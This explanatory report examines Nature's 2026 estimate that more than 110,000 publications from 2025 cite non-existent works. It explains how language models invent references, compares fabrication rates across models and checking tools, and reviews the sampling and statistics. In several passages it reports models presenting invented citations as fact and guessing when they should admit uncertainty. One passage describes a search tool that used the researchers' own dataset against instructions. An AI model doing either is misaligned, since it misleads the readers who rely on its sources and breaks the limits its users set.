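# Nature's April 2026 analysis of AI-fabricated references in scientific papers

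## What references are for and how language models invent them

*Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI examined more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and confirmed that 65 cited at least one work that does not seem to exist (Naddaf and Quill, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, 2026). If the same rate holds for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from that year, more than 110,000 contain such a reference.

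A reference is an entry in a paper's list of cited works. Walters and Wilder (2023) write in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* that accurate references supply evidence for claims, let readers judge that evidence, set new findings in context and draw attention to gaps in the research. Most readers never look a reference up. They assume that the work exists and says roughly what the paper implies, so even an unchecked reference makes a claim more credible.

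A reference entry consists of metadata, the fields that describe a publication: authors, title, journal, year, volume, pages and usually a DOI. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that should lead to only one publication. Most publishers register their DOIs with an organisation called Crossref, where they also deposit metadata and reference lists. Crossref does not hold the papers themselves. The full texts of many biomedical papers are in two linked repositories, PubMed Central and Europe PMC.

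Google Scholar is a search engine with broader and less selective coverage. It searches the body of an article as well as its title, so it can return many more results. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, report 183 results there for "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern, against 11 in Web of Science, a subscription index that covers only titles, abstracts and keywords. But Google Scholar also creates records, with no document attached, for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a record there doesn't prove that a work exists. A work missing from any one database may still exist, since none of them covers everything.

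### Faulty references before ChatGPT

Some faulty references describe a real work incorrectly, with a typo in an author's name or a year that is off by one, and a patient reader can usually still find the paper. A fabricated reference points to a work that does not exist (the term implies nothing about what the author intended). A reference can also be accurate while the work it names does not support the claim beside it. Someone has to read the work to find this problem, because a database lookup will not reveal it.

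That last fault is common in AI output. Al Kalbani and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven AI models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. In their own tests, Al Kalbani and colleagues found that Google's NotebookLM attributed a sentence to a 2024 article that does not contain it. The sentence came word for word from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

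All of these faults are older than AI writing tools. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, checked references in papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their program flagged references whose titles had no close match in databases or on the web, and sixteen assistants then checked the flagged entries by hand. In each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers contained at least one reference that was badly wrong or untraceable. ChatGPT only became public in November 2022, so the figures for the earlier years are a fair baseline for human error. They undercount it, because the program compared only titles and missed errors such as a wrong year or page number.

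Two of their examples show how such errors arose without a chatbot. A 2022 security paper cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but the team searched the complete proceedings and found no such paper. Sixteen other papers gave the same wrong title for a well-known 2020 article on image recognition. That error probably came from the "cite" button on the website that hosted the article.

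### How a model writes a reference to nothing

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text by predicting likely continuations. It is trained on an enormous body of text, including reference lists. Training sets numerical weights that make some continuations more likely than others, but it does not give the model an internal catalogue of references to search.

Suppose a user asks an LLM with no search tool for a paper on treatments for binge eating. The model builds its answer a fragment at a time. The topic makes certain researchers' surnames likely, and a surname makes certain co-authors likely. The title is made of words that these researchers often use. The model then adds a journal that publishes this kind of work, a volume number that suits the year, a page range of ordinary length and a DOI that begins like the journal's other DOIs. Each fragment fits the ones before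 it, but nothing checks whether the whole reference matches a real publication. Researchers call the result a hallucination, meaning false content that an LLM presents as fact.

Xu and colleagues point out that references are easy to imitate because their form is rigid. But Walters and Wilder note that replacing a word with a good synonym, which is harmless in ordinary prose, ruins a title as a search string.

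Many of the references that language models produce are nevertheless correct. Walters and Wilder objected in 2023 that prediction alone might be expected to get every reference wrong, and guessed that ChatGPT might recognise bibliographic data and copy it exactly. Later tests suggest a simpler explanation. The reference to a famous paper occurs so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is the correct one, whereas references to obscure papers are rare. If so, real references should recur when someone repeats the same request, and fabricated ones should vary. Naser (2026) found this pattern in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, after putting each request to ten models three times. Of the references that a model gave in at least two of the three runs, 88.9% matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once.

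Language models invent references most often when they cite recent work, which has had little time to appear in their training text. When Xu and colleagues tested models, the share of references that matched no real title rose from about 28% for those dated 2000 to almost 99% for those dated 2025.

A model could answer that it has no reliable reference, but Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common training and evaluation methods encourage models to guess rather than admit uncertainty. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis discuss this argument in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026). Asking the model afterwards whether a reference is real does not help much. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 entries to judge, half of them sound, and the average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

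When a language model has a search tool, the software sends a query to an index or the open web and adds the results to the model's input, so the model can copy a title and author names from them. The model still writes the reference by prediction, however, so it may copy a detail incorrectly. It may also add references generated from its weights to those the search returned.

### The GPT-4o experiment

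Naddaf and Quill cite an experiment on the problem, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025). In June 2025, the psychologists asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to act as an academic researcher and write six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 references. The reviews covered three disorders chosen because they have been studied to different extents: major depressive disorder the most, binge eating disorder less, and body dysmorphic disorder the least. For each disorder, the model wrote a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments, each in a new session.

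The team then searched Google Scholar for every reference and tried four other search services for those they couldn't find. Finally, they went through the relevant issue of the journal. They counted a reference as real if they could find a publication that closely matched its title and authors, even if other details were wrong.

GPT-4o produced 176 references, of which 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45%) contained errors, most often in the DOI. The fabricated references included 33 DOIs, 21 of which led to real but unrelated articles, so a DOI did not show that a reference was genuine.

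| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialised review |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

The topic had a fairly clear effect, with 6% of the references on depression fabricated, against 28% and 29% for the other two disorders. The effect of the narrower prompt is much less certain. It was large for binge eating disorder but reversed for body dysmorphic disorder, and the difference over all six reviews (17% against 24%) could be due to chance. Each cell of the table also comes from a single review, and the same prompt gives a different text on another run, so the 46% in particular may reflect one bad review more than the effect of specialised prompts.

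The experiment is now dated, and it was not the first of its kind. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder gave two earlier OpenAI models 42 essay topics and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. GPT-4o's 20%, two years later, looks like no progress over GPT-4, although the topics and tasks were different.

### Rates across models

Larger comparisons followed in 2026, with widely differing results. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and classed between 14% (DeepSeek) and 95% (Tencent's Hunyuan) as invalid. Their prompt demanded an exact number of references and forbade an empty answer, which strongly pushes a model to guess when it has no more real references to give. Naser reports "hallucination" rates between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). The field mattered here too, with a rate of 27% in AI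 and language processing and 50% in structural engineering. All ten models did worse when asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones, by 19 percentage points on average.

Most of what Naser counts as hallucinated, however, closely resembles a real work. The program scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its similarity to a database record and accepted only scores of 80 or more. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the range of hallucination rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate, for example, falls from 28.9% to 14.0%. Xu and colleagues, who used different questions and a different matching rule, found a rate of 14.2% for the same model. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a further study that called a reference hallucinated if any two of title, first author and year were wrong, which counts garbled references to real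 works along with invented ones.

The most careful of these comparisons, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), counts different kinds of error separately. The researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and none had web search. The researchers searched four indexes for every title and checked possible matches by hand. Of the 24,518 responses, 55% were fabricated and only 15% were correct in every field. The five models released in 2026 did better, at 35% and 32%. The test was hard because 50 of the 69 removed references were themselves fabricated, and a suitable real paper may not exist for some of those passages.

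Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21% of its references. Apart from Claude Haiku 4.5, the other models rarely declined. The small model Ministral 3B had the highest rate, 98.4%.

A model's ability to name a real paper was separate from its ability to describe it correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each supplied a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of responses, but Opus listed their authors correctly 79% of the time and Sonnet only 29%. Across models, the most common mistake was to give the correct first author followed by invented co-authors. A reader who searches for the title will find the paper and may not notice that the co-authors are wrong.

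The figures were better on an easier task, in which Mobini and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, again without search, to choose 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 published papers. They matched 78.3% of these references to real works when the model ran at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much computation it uses before answering, and 84.8% at high effort. At high effort, 6.8% had no plausible match and the rest were doubtful.

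In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues had five search-enabled tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic look for articles that contain the phrase "Spanish plume". The best tool found only 42 of 102 known articles, but every article the five tools named exists. Two of the five reports gave real articles the wrong titles. A sixth search named one article that does not exist and gave it the DOI of an unrelated paper. The researchers left that search out of the scoring because the tool had used their own published dataset against instructions. These results are encouraging, but the task was narrow, and the prompt asked for proof that each article contained the phrase.

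Older search tools did worse on a related measure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited as sources. Between 3% and 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, so they had probably never existed. A web address is not a full reference, and most of those systems date from 2025 or earlier. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning search on, but they used a third-party interface that may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

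Tighter control over what a model can cite seems to prevent fabrication. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), two OpenAI models that could cite only the real papers supplied to them produced 168 references, none of them fabricated. This approach requires someone to find the papers first.

### From the model to the manuscript

The most obvious way researchers encounter this output is in a literature search, when they ask a chatbot what to read on a subject and paste the answer into a draft. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools admitted citing AI-suggested papers they had not read. The survey had only 94 usable responses, some from people recruited through social media, and people tend to under-report bad habits.

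Invented references can also enter a paper during drafting. When someone asks a language model for a paragraph of background with sources, the references arrive already attached to plausible sentences, which makes them easy to accept. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of LLM-assisted writing, though much of that may be polishing that left the references alone. Translation can also introduce faulty references. Chris Graf, research-integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had been able to document how a translation tool did this.

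A language model can introduce errors even when an author asks it only to format existing references, because it writes the list out afresh and may rephrase titles, change DOIs or add entries. Fiorillo (2026) describes one such case in *Confabulated references in the age of AI*. In March 2024, the journal *Environment and Planning E* published an article on wildlife disease policy with several non-existent references, including one to a paper dated 2026. The original manuscript had contained accurate references, taken from the lead author's master's thesis. Before submission, and without telling the co-authors, the lead author had asked ChatGPT to format and "update" them.

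## How Nature and Grounded AI checked 4,000 publications

Invented references often come to light because one reader happens to check. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions, reported that a reader acting on a hunch searched for all 14 references in a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal, and found that 12 did not exist. Learning how often this happens requires checking publications picked without knowing whether anything is wrong with them. *Nature*'s news team did this with Grounded AI, a company that makes citation-checking software.

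### The sample

Nature and Grounded AI used Europe PMC and Crossref to randomly select more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers: Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Journal papers, book chapters and conference proceedings were eligible. They took the same number from each publisher and each month, which works out to roughly 800 per publisher, or 67 per publisher per month.

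Crossref also registers chapters and proceedings, and using it alongside Europe PMC extended the sample beyond biomedicine. The sample was spread evenly over 2025. Because the problem was growing, a sample drawn mostly from December would have reflected the end of the year rather than the whole year.

Because the sample includes equal numbers of papers from each publisher, it gives a small publisher's papers as much weight as a large one's, although Elsevier publishes many times more than Sage. This design is sensible for comparing publishers but less suitable for calculating an overall rate, unless the publishers' rates are similar or someone reweights the results by each publisher's output.

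### How Veracity matches a reference

Grounded AI's tool, Veracity, takes each entry in a reference list and looks for the publication it describes. If there is no exact match, the tool finds the closest one and compares it with the entry field by field. It then sorts the discrepancies into major and minor issues.

The two classes reflect different likely causes. If the title, authors and journal match a database record and only the volume number differs, somebody probably made a typing mistake. If nothing in the databases resembles the title, a typing mistake is unlikely. Nick Morley, Grounded AI's head of product, uses the term "Franken-references" for cases between these extremes, which combine parts of real publications. His example in *The fake citation landscape* is a genuine paper on conflict in families of hospice patients, which a later article cited with the correct title and authors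 but the wrong journal.

According to SciFlow (2026), a writing platform that is building Veracity into its software, the tool also warns about retracted papers and about references that may not support the sentences that cite them. Those functions are useful to an editor but have little to do with *Nature*'s question of whether the cited work could be found.

Veracity treats a missing paper from a well-indexed journal as the most serious issue, because an unmatched title is strong evidence of fabrication only when the databases hold nearly all of the journal's articles. As an invented example, suppose that authors cite two journals 100,000 times each, and that 100 of the references to each journal are fabricated. If the databases hold 99.9% of the first journal's articles, about 100 genuine references to it will also have no match, so about half of the unmatched references are fabricated.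 If the databases hold only 60% of the articles in the second, a regional journal, about 40,000 genuine references will have no match, and only about one unmatched reference in 400 is fabricated.

This rule also makes the check weaker for some literatures than for others. An invented article in a small journal, a local-language periodical or an old book series is less likely to push a publication to the top of the list, because the databases often lack real articles from these sources too.

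### The risk score and the synthetic papers

A list of unmatched references is far too long to check by hand. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises a biomedical audit of about 2.5 million papers with 125.6 million references, or about 50 per paper. At that rate, *Nature*'s 4,000 publications would contain about 200,000 references. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine references would produce about 2,000 false alarms, and about 40% of papers with 50 references would have at least one.

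Grounded AI therefore gave each publication a risk score, meant to rank publications with AI-generated references above those with ordinary mistakes. To build the score, the company needed to know which mistakes are typical of AI. Published papers are a poor guide because nobody knows for certain which of their references a language model wrote, so the company generated its own papers. In *Large scale hallucinated citation problem in published literature*, Morley, posting as cyclecycle (2026), wrote that the company analysed 20,000 papers produced through ChatGPT's programming interface and used their errors to classify the errors in the real publications.

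An error is useful for this purpose only if AI makes it much more often than people do. Wrong DOIs are common in AI output, as the GPT-4o experiment showed, but Morley lists other causes: typing mistakes, faults in the software that reads scanned text, and journals that change hands and get new identifiers. A bad DOI on its own should therefore add little to a score. The score should rise a lot when a plausible title matches no known publication, is credited to people who do publish on the subject, and is placed in a journal that the databases cover completely.

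The synthetic training papers came from ChatGPT, but researchers in 2025 also used Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and dedicated literature tools, which may make different mistakes. ChatGPT also wrote each paper from start to finish, whereas a human author might add two suggested references to forty they chose themselves. The score is probably better at detecting long runs of invented references than a single one in an otherwise careful list.

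The score determined the order in which people checked the publications. An inaccurate score could waste the checkers' time or hide a bad publication further down the list, but it could not by itself add a publication to the final count.

### The manual check

*Nature*'s team manually checked the suspect references in the 100 highest-scoring publications, about 2.5% of the sample. They followed a flow chart, checking the link or DOI first, then searching the web, and finally looking in the journal's own archive.

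The first step, checking the DOI, is quick and confirms many references. If the DOI leads to the publication described, the work exists. If it leads elsewhere, the work may or may not exist, as two of Morley's examples show. One reference cites a paper about ultrasound-guided biopsy of thyroid nodules. Its DOI works, so someone who checked only that could have accepted the reference, but it opens a completely different article, and the paper does not seem to exist. The other cites a real trial of light treatment for sensitivity after tooth bleaching, which a checker could have rejected because the DOI is wrong.

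A web search for the title would have found the tooth-bleaching trial. It can also find works that scholarly databases leave out, such as reports, theses and conference papers on an institution's website. But failing to find a work through a web search is not good evidence that it doesn't exist, since many genuine articles have never had a page that a search engine could index.

This is why the last step matters. The checker opens the journal's archive, goes to the volume and issue in the reference and looks for the article. If the archive is complete and some other paper occupies the cited pages, the reference is wrong as it stands, and the only remaining possibility is that the article appeared elsewhere. Morley recommends the same combination, a title search followed by a look at the issue, and applies it to this reference:

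> Holder, T., et al.: Momentum-space topology in materials. Nat. Commun. 12, 2389 (2021)

A physicist named Tobias Holder has published in *Nature Communications* on related subjects, so an expert would have little reason to doubt the reference. But the journal contains no such paper, and a wider search finds no similar title. *Nature Communications* is online and free to read, so this negative result is about as firm as one can be.

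*Nature* called a reference invalid if it failed all three steps, and counted any publication with at least one invalid reference. "Invalid" covers only works that the team could not find, whatever the reason. The procedure is lenient towards garbled references, because a web search would find the hospice paper despite the wrong journal, or a real article listed with the wrong authors. A study that counted every Franken-reference as fake would get a higher figure from the same publications.

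### Sixty-five, twenty-two and thirteen

Of the 100 publications, 65 contained at least one invalid reference. The suspect references in another 22 were genuine, and the team could not decide about the other 13. If all 13 contained an invalid reference, the total would be 78.

The 22 false alarms show how often real works look missing to a program. Some databases list a translated article only under its original title, so a search for the English title fails. Morley warns about this, and about journals whose contents are hard to access. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that a team at Columbia University used AI to separate fabrications from harmless discrepancies such as informally abbreviated titles. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references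 were metadata mismatches, valid variants or ordinary irregularities.

Sometimes the program misreads the reference list. It may cut a title short or run two entries together, and then search for the wrong title. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a study of 50 recent survey papers about language models, reported that 17% of references were fabricated because of the way it extracted and classified citations. Rereading the references from the papers' source files gave a rate of about 0.14%.

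Badalova and Mayr did not test Veracity, but they measured the same weakness in five other checking tools. They first checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from wrong DOIs to untraceable works. They then ran the tools on the same references.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were correct |
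|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |

Even the best of these tools was right only about half the time when it flagged a reference as bad, in a test where almost a third of the references were bad. In a random sample of the literature, where bad references are rare, nearly all the flags would be wrong.

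Veracity correctly flagged between 65 and 78 of the 100 publications on its list, which compares well with these results, but the two tests measured different things. *Nature* checked only the top of a ranking, where a tool should be most reliable. It also judged whole publications, so Veracity could be wrong about several references in a paper and still be right about the paper if one of the others was invalid. The 65% is therefore not an accuracy rate for Veracity, and a publisher that ran the tool on every submission and followed up every warning should expect a lower share of those warnings to be correct.

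Resolving the 13 unclear publications depends on having an archive to consult. Suppose a reference cites a 1994 article in a journal that has since closed and never put its back issues online. The DOI step fails because the article never had one, and the web search finds nothing. The third step is impossible without a library that holds the printed volume, so the checker can't tell whether the reference is real or a model made it up. A translated title causes similar trouble when the journal's website exists only in another language, because the checker has to guess the original title.

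Keeping these cases in a separate category was cautious, but it means the count leans towards references that are easy to disprove, mostly to journal articles in accessible archives. An invented book chapter or an invented article in an obscure periodical is more likely to be classed as "unclear".

Nobody checked the other roughly 3,900 publications in the same way. Some may well contain invalid references that Veracity missed or scored too low, so 65 is a minimum for the sample.

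### The five publishers

Each of the five publishers had more than five publications with invalid references, and there was no clear trend among them. An even split would be 13 publications each, but with numbers this small, chance could easily give one publisher 9 and another 17. A real difference would have to be large to stand out, so these results can't be used to rank the publishers.

The count also does not distinguish between honest and dishonest authors. A reference that a translation tool altered beyond recognition counts the same as one that a chatbot made up, since both are useless to a reader. But a publisher deciding what to do about the author needs to know what happened. Kim Eggleton, who runs research integrity at IOP Publishing, a physics publisher that was not in the sample, describes how hard this is to judge from the outside in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here’s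 how we’re tackling it* (2026). Eggleton writes that direct evidence of intent is rare and that every author who is questioned pleads carelessness.

### Who had an interest in the result

Grounded AI sells the kind of check that the study suggests publishers need. Knowledgespeak's *Beilstein partners with GroundedAI to strengthen citation verification* reports that eleven publishers and software vendors use its Veracity tool. It does not name them all, so it does not show whether any of the five publishers in the sample was a customer. Other deals put the tool inside submission software, such as the one announced in *eWorkflow partners with Grounded AI to integrate Veracity* (2025), carried by the publishers' trade association ALPSP. The company also helped develop Alchemist Review, an AI assistant for journal editors, according to ALPSP's *IOP Publishing explores expanded use of Alchemist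 Review for editorial workflows* (2025).

A high count was good for this business, and Morley has used the work to promote it. In a post two days after the feature appeared online, he estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of papers were affected in 2025, while *Nature* projected more than 110,000. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since Morley wrote of "fake/frankenstein citations" and *Nature* left out garbled references to works it could find. But he did not explain his figure, and *Nature*'s is the better one to quote.

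Grounded AI's software selected the 100 publications for inspection, and *Nature*'s team decided which of them counted. This limited how far the company's interest could affect the count of 65. If the software had flagged too many references, the journalists could have rejected the extra false alarms. If it had ranked the publications poorly, the count would have been lower, against the company's interest.

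*Nature* also had a conflict of interest, because its publisher, Springer Nature, was one of the five publishers being examined. This gave *Nature* an incentive to find a low figure for Springer Nature, although its news stories routinely state that the news team is editorially independent of the company. The same journalists had to decide which doubtful references to call unclear. There is no breakdown of the 13 unclear publications by publisher, so outsiders can't check whether the team treated all five alike. There is no sign of unequal treatment, and Springer Nature did not do clearly better than the other publishers.

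### What is public

Neither *Nature* nor Grounded AI appears to have published a separate method paper, a dataset or a list of the 65 publications. The 20,000 synthetic papers and the formula for the risk score also seem to be unavailable. Morley's article links to real papers with faulty references. He says Veracity found all of them automatically, but he does not say whether any were in *Nature*'s sample.

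A news organisation has reasons to withhold such a list. Publishing it would identify hundreds of authors, some of whom may only have trusted a translation program, and a feature is not a research paper. Other groups have been more open, however. Badalova and Mayr deposited their judgements on each reference in a public repository, and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* came with its code, the saved database responses and a record of each decision. With such material, a librarian could try to resolve the 13 unclear publications.

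The most valuable missing detail is where the 65 publications stood in the ranking. If nearly all were among the first 70, Veracity had probably found most of what it could, and checking another hundred publications would have added little. If invalid references were still turning up near the 100th place, the team stopped checking while there were more to find.

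## What the estimate of 110,000 publications rests on

Naddaf and Quill took the rate in the sample, 65 of about 4,000 publications (1.6%), and multiplied it by the "7 million or so" scholarly publications of 2025. That gives roughly 114,000. They wrote "more than 110,000", probably because the sample was slightly larger than 4,000. They did not give its exact size, but a sample of 4,100 would give 111,000.

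Each publication in the sample therefore represents about 1,750 in the wider literature. If *Nature*'s team wrongly counted or missed one publication, the estimate would be off by about 1,750.

Each publication counts once toward the total, whether it is a chapter with one untraceable reference or an article with twenty, so nobody can work out from the total how many fabricated references there are.

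### Four figures for one study

The feature gives two figures. Its subtitle refers to "tens of thousands" of publications and its text to "at least tens of thousands", while a later calculation gives more than 110,000. As worded, the lower figure counts publications that probably contain invalid references generated by AI, and the higher one counts those with invalid references of any origin. Naddaf and Quill do not say whether they intended this distinction. They may just have been wary of putting a six-digit number based on 65 cases at the top of the article.

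Two more figures have circulated outside the feature. The table shows how many publications in a sample of 4,000 would need to contain an invalid reference to produce each of the four figures.

| Figure for 2025 | Where it appears | Publications needed in a sample of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 | Some summaries of the feature | 6 |
| At least tens of thousands | Naddaf and Quill | 12 (for 20,000) |
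| More than 110,000 | Naddaf and Quill | 63 |
| Hundreds of thousands | Morley, posting as cyclecycle | 115 (for 200,000) |

The feature neither states the figure of 10,000 nor includes a calculation that produces it. Somebody probably turned "at least tens of thousands" into a numeral by choosing the smallest five-digit number. The figure is almost certainly true as a minimum but misleading as a summary, because *Nature*'s team confirmed about eleven times that many cases.

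For Morley's "hundreds of thousands" to be right, the sample would have to contain at least 50 more publications with fabricated references than the team confirmed. That is possible because the team checked only 100 publications by hand.

The data best support a central estimate of about 110,000 publications with at least one invalid reference, meaning one that nobody can find. "Tens of thousands" is a sensible minimum. If the five publishers in the sample produced 40% of the year's 7 million publications (an assumed share) and no other publisher printed any invalid references, the total would still be about 45,000.

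However, a different method of finding fabricated references can give a much lower number. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* that the Columbia University audit found them in one of every 458 papers for 2025. If that rate held for all 7 million publications, the total would be about 15,000.

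### What chance alone could do

Another random sample of 4,000 publications would probably have contained slightly more or fewer than 65 confirmed cases. When events are rare and independent, the count in a sample typically varies by about its own square root, which here is 8. A 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 51 cases to 83. That is 1.3% to 2.1% of the sample, which projects to between 89,000 and 145,000 publications.

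The range is wide because the estimate rests on only 65 cases from a sample of 4,000 publications. To halve its width, the team would have needed to sample about 16,000 publications and check four times as many suspected cases.

If all 13 unclear publications contained an invalid reference, the projection would be about 137,000, with a 95% range of 110,000 to 170,000. Probably not all of them did. According to Naddaf and Quill, this group included references to articles in regional non-English journals, which are hard to look up, and references with mismatched details that looked like plausible human errors.

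These ranges are calculated as if the sample were a simple random draw from the whole literature, but it was drawn in equal shares from five publishers, and a program chose which publications people would look at. The errors from these choices do not shrink as the sample grows, and some may be larger than the sampling error.

### Why the true number may be higher

The count left out every publication below the top 100 in Grounded AI's ranking. Naddaf and Quill write that the analysis found "a few hundred more" with some risk of hallucinated references. If there were 300 of these and one in ten contained an invalid reference, the count would rise by 30 and the projection to about 166,000. If one in six did, the projection would pass 200,000 and Morley's figure would be right. The share should be lower than the 65% found in the top 100, but either of these shares would not be surprising. Checking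 even 50 of the lower-ranked publications, chosen at random, would have allowed the share to be estimated.

The software may have scored some of the remaining publications, which number more than 3,000, too low. If one in a hundred of these contained a fabricated reference, the projection would rise by more than 50,000 publications.

The sample left out all but five publishers. Kathryn Weber-Boer, director of scientometrics at the research-data company Digital Science, told Naddaf and Quill that the true number of hallucinated references is "almost certainly higher", because large publishers have more resources for checking references than small ones. (The group that operates Digital Science is the majority shareholder of Springer Nature, one of the large publishers in question.)

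Some evidence supports Weber-Boer's argument. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, says that Veracity flags about ten times as many problem references in manuscripts submitted to publishers as in published work. He takes this to mean that publishers remove many of them before publication. If he is right, a publisher that does not check references would print far more of them, and it may also receive manuscripts that stricter journals have rejected. But rejected manuscripts tend to be worse in other ways too, so part of the tenfold difference may come from editors rejecting papers for those other weaknesses.

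Journal quality only roughly predicts how common fabricated references are. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) found markedly more untraceable references in the tenth of biomedical journals with the least scientific impact and markedly fewer in the top tenth, but no steady trend between them. A small publisher with respectable journals may therefore do no worse than Elsevier.

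If the five publishers produced half of the 7 million publications and other publishers' rate was twice theirs, the total would be about 171,000 instead of 110,000.

Naddaf and Quill add that rates may be higher in fields such as computer science, where researchers adopted language models quickly. Much computer science research appears in the proceedings of the IEEE and the ACM, neither of which was in the sample.

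### What could lower it or shift it

*Nature* did not release the counts for each publisher, so outsiders cannot weight the results by publisher size to correct for the equal quotas. That correction might change the estimate.

Suppose the five publishers account for 35%, 30%, 15%, 13% and 7% of their combined output, and their counts in the sample, from largest to smallest publisher, were 9, 10, 13, 16 and 17. These add up to 65, but because the largest publishers have the fewest cases, the weighted rate is 1.4% and the projection falls to about 100,000. If the counts were reversed, with 17 for the largest publisher, the projection would rise to about 128,000. Naddaf and Quill found no clear trend across publishers, so weighting by output would probably not change the estimate by more than it does in these examples.

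Naddaf and Quill do not say where the 7 million figure comes from or what it includes. Scholarly databases hold many items with few or no references, such as editorials, book reviews, letters, corrections and meeting abstracts. The analysis used reference lists from Crossref and full texts from Europe PMC.

If the sample contained only items with a usable reference list, the 1.6% applies only to such items. If a fifth of the 7 million publications have no references, the projection would then fall to about 91,000. If the sample also included items without a usable list, the 1.6% already accounts for them. The projection could then be too low, because the software would find no fabricated references in a publication whose publisher did not deposit its references with Crossref.

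The rounding of "7 million or so" has a smaller effect. At 6.5 million the projection would be 106,000, and at 7.5 million it would be 122,000.

The sample probably overrepresents biomedicine, especially open-access biomedicine, because Europe PMC was used as a source, although Naddaf and Quill say that all the publishers' subject areas were represented. This would lower the projection if biomedical authors cite fewer non-existent works than authors in other fields, and raise it if they cite more. A breakdown of the 65 by field would show which is the case.

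Some of the 65 publications may also have been counted by mistake, because the works that seemed invented were real. The manual check was careful, but it could still fail to find a report that has vanished from an institution's website, or an article cited with the wrong journal and a badly translated title. Five such mistakes would lower the projection by about 9,000. The publications that nobody checked have a larger effect, and most of the doubtful cases had already gone into the unclear group.

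Together, these problems mean the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. On reasonable assumptions, the downward corrections would reduce it to around 90,000 or 100,000. Accounting for the unchecked publications and the missing publishers could each raise it by 50,000 or more.

### From "invalid" to "made by AI"

*Nature*'s manual check could not establish who or what had invented an untraceable reference. The feature's diagram of the method says only that the untraceable references "might have been hallucinated". But its subtitle refers to publications that might include invalid references "generated by AI", and attributing the references to AI needs separate evidence.

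People cited non-existent works before language models were available, as the examples collected by Xu and colleagues show. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay also argues that these references are not just a problem of language models. An author may copy a faulty entry from someone else's paper, or a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of papers, may pad a reference list with invented works.

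Naddaf and Quill report no control sample, the usual way to separate the old problem of invalid references from the new one of AI fabrication. Grounded AI could have run Veracity on 4,000 publications from 2019, ranked them with the same score and given *Nature*'s team the top 100 to check. If the team had found invalid references in 5 of those, nearly all of the 65 publications from 2025 would need a new explanation, but if it had found them in 40, most would not.

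Zhao and colleagues studied 111 million references. Until late 2022, their program failed to match a fairly steady share of them, mostly because of formatting faults and works missing from the databases. They treated this share as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess in later years as hallucinated. This method cannot identify any particular reference as AI-made, but it keeps ordinary errors from inflating the total. They also found more unmatched references in papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI assistance, which supports the link to language models.

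Other studies give a rough idea of what a control might have shown. At the rates that Xu and colleagues found at conferences from 2020 to 2024, a sample of 4,000 publications would contain 30 to 39 with a badly wrong or untraceable reference. Subtracting these from the 65 leaves 26 to 35 publications, or about 45,000 to 61,000 in the projection. This deduction is surely too large, because Xu and colleagues included badly garbled references to real works, most of which *Nature* would have accepted as genuine, and because some researchers were already using AI in the later years.

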